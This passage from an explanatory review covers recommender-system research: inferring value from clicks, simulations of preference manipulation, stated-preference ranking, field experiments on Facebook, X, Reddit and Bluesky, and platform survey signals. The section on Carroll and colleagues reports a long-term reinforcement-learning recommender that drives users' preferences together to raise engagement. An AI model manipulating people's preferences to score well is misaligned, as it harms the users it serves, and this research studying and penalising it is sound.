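| Following a link | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Replying | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Liking | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Retweeting | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Staying on the post for over 20 seconds | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Quoting the post | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model can also distinguish combinations of actions, which fixed weights can't. A long stay in the app raises the probability to 0.91 if the user opened the notification from the home screen. The probability is only 0.64 if they clicked it in the notifications tab, probably because they were already in the app and might have stayed anyway.

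The order of the actions is more informative than the exact figures, which depend on strong assumptions. Milli and colleagues chose the starting probability of 0.5 themselves. To estimate how clicking relates to value, they compared notifications chosen by the algorithm with others sent at random, and assumed that users valued half of the first group and none of the second. They warn that this method is rough. For example, if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, users would click more on its notifications without valuing them more.

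They checked whether the model's estimates were plausible, and most are. They recommend comparing the estimates with users' own answers about what they value, but did not do this themselves. The figure for staying over 20 seconds is the most doubtful, because it makes lingering better evidence of value than a like. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, moreish content makes users linger. A user who can't look away from a quarrel and regrets it an hour later probably didn't press "See less often". The anchor identifies posts that people reject on the spot, so the model may count many guilty pleasures as valued.

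A different anchor would change what "value" means. Milli and colleagues considered using likes as the anchor, but people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation politely. The researchers regard the choice of anchor as a decision about what the platform ought to value, which the designer can't make from the data alone.

### Recommendations that change preferences

These models treat a person's tastes as fixed while the platform learns them. But someone who sees a lot of football may come to like football, so a recommender can raise engagement by changing users' tastes as well as by finding posts that match them.

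In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how a recommender system can shift its users' preferences. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle. The users started with similar preferences and gradually adopted ones they expected the feed to satisfy. Users in some parts of the circle made more predictable choices, which made them easier to keep engaged.

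Carroll and colleagues compared three recommenders. The first maximised engagement at the next step only, the second used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term, and the third did the same with a penalty for changing users' preferences in ways the researchers didn't consider safe. Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

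| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but was worthless when judged by the preferences users started with. It had driven nearly everyone to the same part of the circle. The next-step recommender did this too, but less strongly, so short-sighted optimisation only partly protects against it.

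The penalty worked, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would. The third recommender's lead on the last two scores is expected, because training rewarded it for all three. It is more encouraging that the method still worked when the researchers replaced the simulation's true rules with a model learned from past feeds and choices. The three scores then totaled 15.5, compared with 16.1 when training used the true rules.

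Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed a simulation that rewards manipulation, and they note that nobody had measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. Their method also requires a correct model of how people choose given their preferences, although it tolerated some error in that model in the simulation.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using a random feed as the standard of natural change, because some people welcome the way a feed changes them. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because the dislike rules out many dishes. A feed that cured the dislike might move this person's tastes far from where a random feed would have left them, and so be penalized for a change the person wanted.

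Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender needs to know people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film, for example, and wish they didn't. People also care how their preferences change. They may welcome a taste they set out to acquire but resent the same taste if a company gave it to them. But the cause of a change can't show whether it was welcome. Ashton and Franklin suggest showing users what the system believes they like, such as musicals from the 1970s, and asking whether that is right. If the system can predict how a recommendation will change someone, it could ask permission first.

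They argue that meta-preferences are a steadier target, since passing a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch but not their wish to be healthy. They concede that a recommender might learn to change meta-preferences too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift anyone's preferences. This would slow the manipulation of both preferences and meta-preferences. It would also slow the change wanted by the person who had asked for help with mushrooms, unless the limit varied with the person's wishes.

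Even with a perfect record of someone's preferences over time, designers would have to choose whether a system should serve that person's past, present or future preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this choice and shows that common training methods can reward a system for influencing what people want or for keeping their preferences from changing.

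### Whose version of the user counts

Lazar and colleagues think platforms should serve people's considered preferences, meaning what they would choose if they had enough information, better options and enough self-control. They propose recommenders built on language models, which would let users describe their goals in plain language, then inspect and correct the system's profile of them. Someone who keeps clicking on arguments could tell the system to stop showing them.

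Some evidence suggests that people like recommendations based on the preferences they wish they had. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders for either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, and tested them on 6,488 participants. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, considered their time better spent and were willing to pay more for the service. Experiments that changed real feeds are a harder test, because the novelty of a feed based on ideal preferences may wear off.

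What people say they want can also be misleading. Someone who asks for documentaries on a form on Sunday may want comedy by Tuesday night, and it isn't obvious that Sunday's answer better reflects what they want. Ashton and Franklin point out that people may report their preferences inaccurately and that the wording of a question affects the answer. People may also know too little about the alternatives. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) found that participants in an experiment would pay for better recommendations but underestimated how much they would benefit from them.

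The other objection is that overriding someone's choices for their own good is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's considered side holds their real preferences. This is plausible for a person who sets a time limit and breaks it, but less so for one who enjoys gossip after work and feels vaguely that they ought to read more science. A designer who treats gossip as a temptation may only be expressing their own taste. Milli's theorem implies that clicks can't prove either that the user really wants the gossip or that they don't.

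Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend banning the chips, and they stress that content can appeal to impulse and also be good for people. A restriction is easiest to defend when users choose it for themselves, as in Milli's menu comparisons. But Lazar and colleagues report that only a small minority of users typically use the controls that platforms already offer. The platform has to pick a default for everyone else, and it is making a decision about what they want whether it ranks their feed by clicks or by their stated ideals.

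## Field tests of feeds not ranked by engagement

A platform can rank posts by engagement, by what users say they want, or by an expected benefit to society, such as less hostility between political parties. A post can rank high by one standard and low by another. A sneering post may draw angry replies from people who would rather not have seen it. A witty attack on the other party may please its readers but make them more hostile to that party's supporters. Researchers have tested alternatives to engagement ranking on real feeds, and some platforms have published their own results.

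### What Twitter's algorithm selected

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023, shortly before it became X. They recruited 806 users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The chronological set reflects people's choices of whom to follow, so any difference between the sets comes from the algorithm.

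Participants read the tweets from both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about each political side. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 puts the average engagement-ranked tweet at the 68th percentile of the chronological ones.

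| Measure | Engagement-ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
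| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant. Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones, so engagement carries some information about what people want. Engagement was a poor guide on politics, where the algorithm picked much angrier tweets and people wanted them less than the newest ones.

The feed seems to have kept this tendency. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked people how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the values in posts from accounts people followed correlated with their own at 0.30. Among those posts, the values the algorithm promoted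 correlated with their own at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked correlated with their values (0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans), but the posts they replied to hardly did (−0.07 and 0.06). Code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts in order to argue with them, the algorithm will send them more posts to argue with. This explanation is tentative, because Epstein and colleagues had usable engagement data from only 149 people and didn't test whether replies caused the mismatch. People may also want to read posts that express values they don't hold.

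### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

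The feed ranked by stated preference was less partisan than Twitter's almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. For example, if a Democrat's feed has two attacks on Republicans and two on Democrats, and the reader wants only the attacks on Republicans, ranking by stated preference halves the hostility but leaves only attacks that confirm what the reader already thinks. The new feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

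This fits poorly with the theory that people have an impulsive side and a better, considered side that emerges when they are asked what they want. Agan and colleagues had found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a deliberate preference and not only a reflex, in which case a survey will record it accurately.

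Many tweets had the same score, so the researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The feed still followed people's answers, and the goal of reducing hostility affected only the order of tied tweets.

The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and nobody used the simulated feed for long.

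It may also matter whether people judge a whole feed or one tweet at a time, because only those judging a whole feed can ask for variety. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 each put together a news feed for an invented person. They prioritised accuracy and diversity, and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The sample was small and included only people whose behaviour had already differed from their stated wishes.

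### Five rankings on three platforms

In the audit, people judged tweets in a survey. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw as they browsed Facebook, Reddit and X. Their experiment had 9,386 participants and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. The researchers tested five rankings, two they chose themselves and three from a competition judged by other academics. All five were designed to benefit society, and none used the participants' stated preferences.

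Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the platform's posts and sent them to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and returned the new feed. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged after the same delay, so a slower page couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
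|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected position | Not significant |
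| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings | −0.044 |

The researchers measured affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 and said how comfortable they were having friends from each. The researchers compared how much these answers changed in the treated and control groups.

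Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which on a bell curve moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. People became warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, which not everyone would count as progress.

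The effect could be due to chance. It passed the usual 5% threshold, but the study had ten primary outcomes, and if the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, though they shared a control group, and two earlier experiments with altered feeds or news subscriptions found reductions of similar size, 2.1 and 1.0 points. A small real effect therefore seems more likely than no effect.

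### Time, experience and well-being

Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Someone who used all three would spend about 15 seconds less a day on them. The researchers don't know why X differed. Diverse Approval, however, significantly reduced time on X.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world on each platform. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, a larger change than the one in polarisation and one with stronger statistical evidence. Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. Trust in other people rose slightly.

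Most of the decline in experience came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both added posts from accounts the user didn't follow, and bad news or a challenge to one's beliefs can be unpleasant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the organisers had no round of user testing to improve the rankings. The ranking that moved insults and outrage down reduced polarisation about as much as Add News, without a significant decline in experience. It looks like the best of the five, although the study was too small to tell them apart reliably.

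A separate experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, also suggests that people can enjoy a calmer feed. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. A third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to a more politically mixed platform.

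How much people enjoy a feed is still a poor guide to its social benefit. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics before and after reading short feeds. Of the five ranking methods tested, personalised engagement ranking produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet participants rated its feeds as more insightful. A platform that relied on users' judgements of which feed taught them most might therefore have chosen the method that misled them.

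### Limits of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The extension worked only in desktop browsers. Participants had to use a desktop computer for at least 30% of their time on social media, so up to 70% could have been on phones, where their feeds stayed the same. This probably made the measured effects smaller than a platform would get by changing its own algorithm. It also makes the figures for time spent less certain, because the extension couldn't have detected participants switching to their phones.

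People who use social media on a desktop and let researchers monitor it for months are unusual. Market research firms recruited the participants, 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis included those who kept it for at least a week. Everyone saw an unaltered feed for the first two weeks, so the new rankings can't have caused anyone to leave before that one-week cutoff. The final survey was completed by 3,739 people, far fewer than the 12,000 the researchers had hoped for. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, but the reasons for leaving may have differed, with some people leaving because they disliked their new feed.

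Software delays made some rankings start a month later than others, and by the final survey people had used an altered feed for only about three to four months. The researchers also had to drop one of their planned measures of engagement because of a fault in recording views on Facebook.

The rankings also relied on proxies. Diverse Approval used GPT-4o-mini to guess what Republicans and Democrats would think of a post, and the researchers did not systematically check the guesses. They also dropped a plan to promote nuanced comments after finding that their nuance classifier mostly measured length, a weakness that reward models share. These errors did limited harm in a six-month experiment, but if a platform used such scores permanently, people who post for a living would learn what scores well.

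Stray and colleagues expect the opposite influence to be stronger. If a whole platform promoted constructive posts, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write them, and users who became less polarised would share less polarising material. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't measure either effect.

### What platforms learn from surveys

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven used surveys about individual posts in their rankings, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Too few users answer for platforms to rank by the answers directly, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted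 and real answers.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of them, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. The researchers used the answers to train a separate part of the model, so that the much larger amount of data on clicks and watch time wouldn't outweigh them.

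Meta has reported two similar efforts. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on how well people said a video matched their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules, which guessed interests from behaviour. The new model raised this to 63.2%. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen.

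| Test | Change in what users said or reported | Change in engagement or return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues, 14 days | "Not interested" feedback −2.6%, reported content −1.4% | Visits per user +0.03% |
| Li and colleagues, 7 days, two settings | Satisfied answers +0.9% and +0.5%, dissatisfied −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% |

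In all three tests, measures of stated preferences and engagement both improved. But Meta measured success partly with the same survey it had used for training, much as OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o measured the approval that training had rewarded. The tests also provide little evidence of what people would want on reflection, because the questions appear while someone is watching or just afterwards. Kuaishou, for example, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after as little as seven seconds. Someone may well be satisfied with each video when asked and later regret spending the evening watching them.

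The question about returning is even further from a considered preference, because it asks people to predict their behaviour. Someone who can't stop watching could honestly answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues tested how well different surveys helped predict whether a user would come back the next day. Adding this question raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, while asking whether a video had been worth the person's time did not improve it. A company that chooses its survey by how well it predicts return visits will therefore prefer to ask people whether they will return than whether a video was worth their time.

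### Giving users direct control

Users can also correct a feed themselves. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook added a "Not Interested" button for its short videos in October 2025. Participants in the platforms' workshop said that few people use such controls, but that their choices tend to agree with surveys and measures of quality. Still, a platform that applies this feedback to everyone may be serving the tastes of an unusual minority.

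Interviewing users about what they want from a feed may work better than giving them settings. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds built from such interviews. Participants preferred these to a baseline feed 48% of the time, preferred the baseline 29% of the time and otherwise had no preference. A structured manual method did no better than the baseline, with 33% preferring it and 28% preferring the baseline.

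### Whether platforms can afford it

Simply replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed can cost a company money and make the feed worse. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most platforms earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, so they need people to keep looking at the screen. In experiments in 2020, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. They also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the normal rankings included some checks on quality.

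Defenders of other rankings reply that surveys and quality scores would supplement engagement data, not replace them, and that platforms can lose little or even gain from the change. The tests by Meta and Kuaishou support this, as does the extra time people spent on X in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume platforms have already found the best trade-off between profit and social benefit.

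The effect of a ranking change on engagement can reverse over time. Cunningham and colleagues recount that when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. Facebook removed some quality measures from the feeds of a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, which would have been too short to detect either reversal.

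This reply covers only changes that eventually pay for themselves. Platforms also choose which experiments to publish, and Meta reports that every deployed use of its survey model improved retention. A feed that people preferred on reflection but used for half an hour less each day would probably never pass such a test. The Copenhagen researchers think regulation may be needed for that reason. Some organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are instead building open-source feeds for Bluesky, where users can switch to a different ranking without waiting for the company to adopt it. That avoids the commercial problem, but the feeds will reach only people who look for them, who may not be the people whose feeds contain the most anger.
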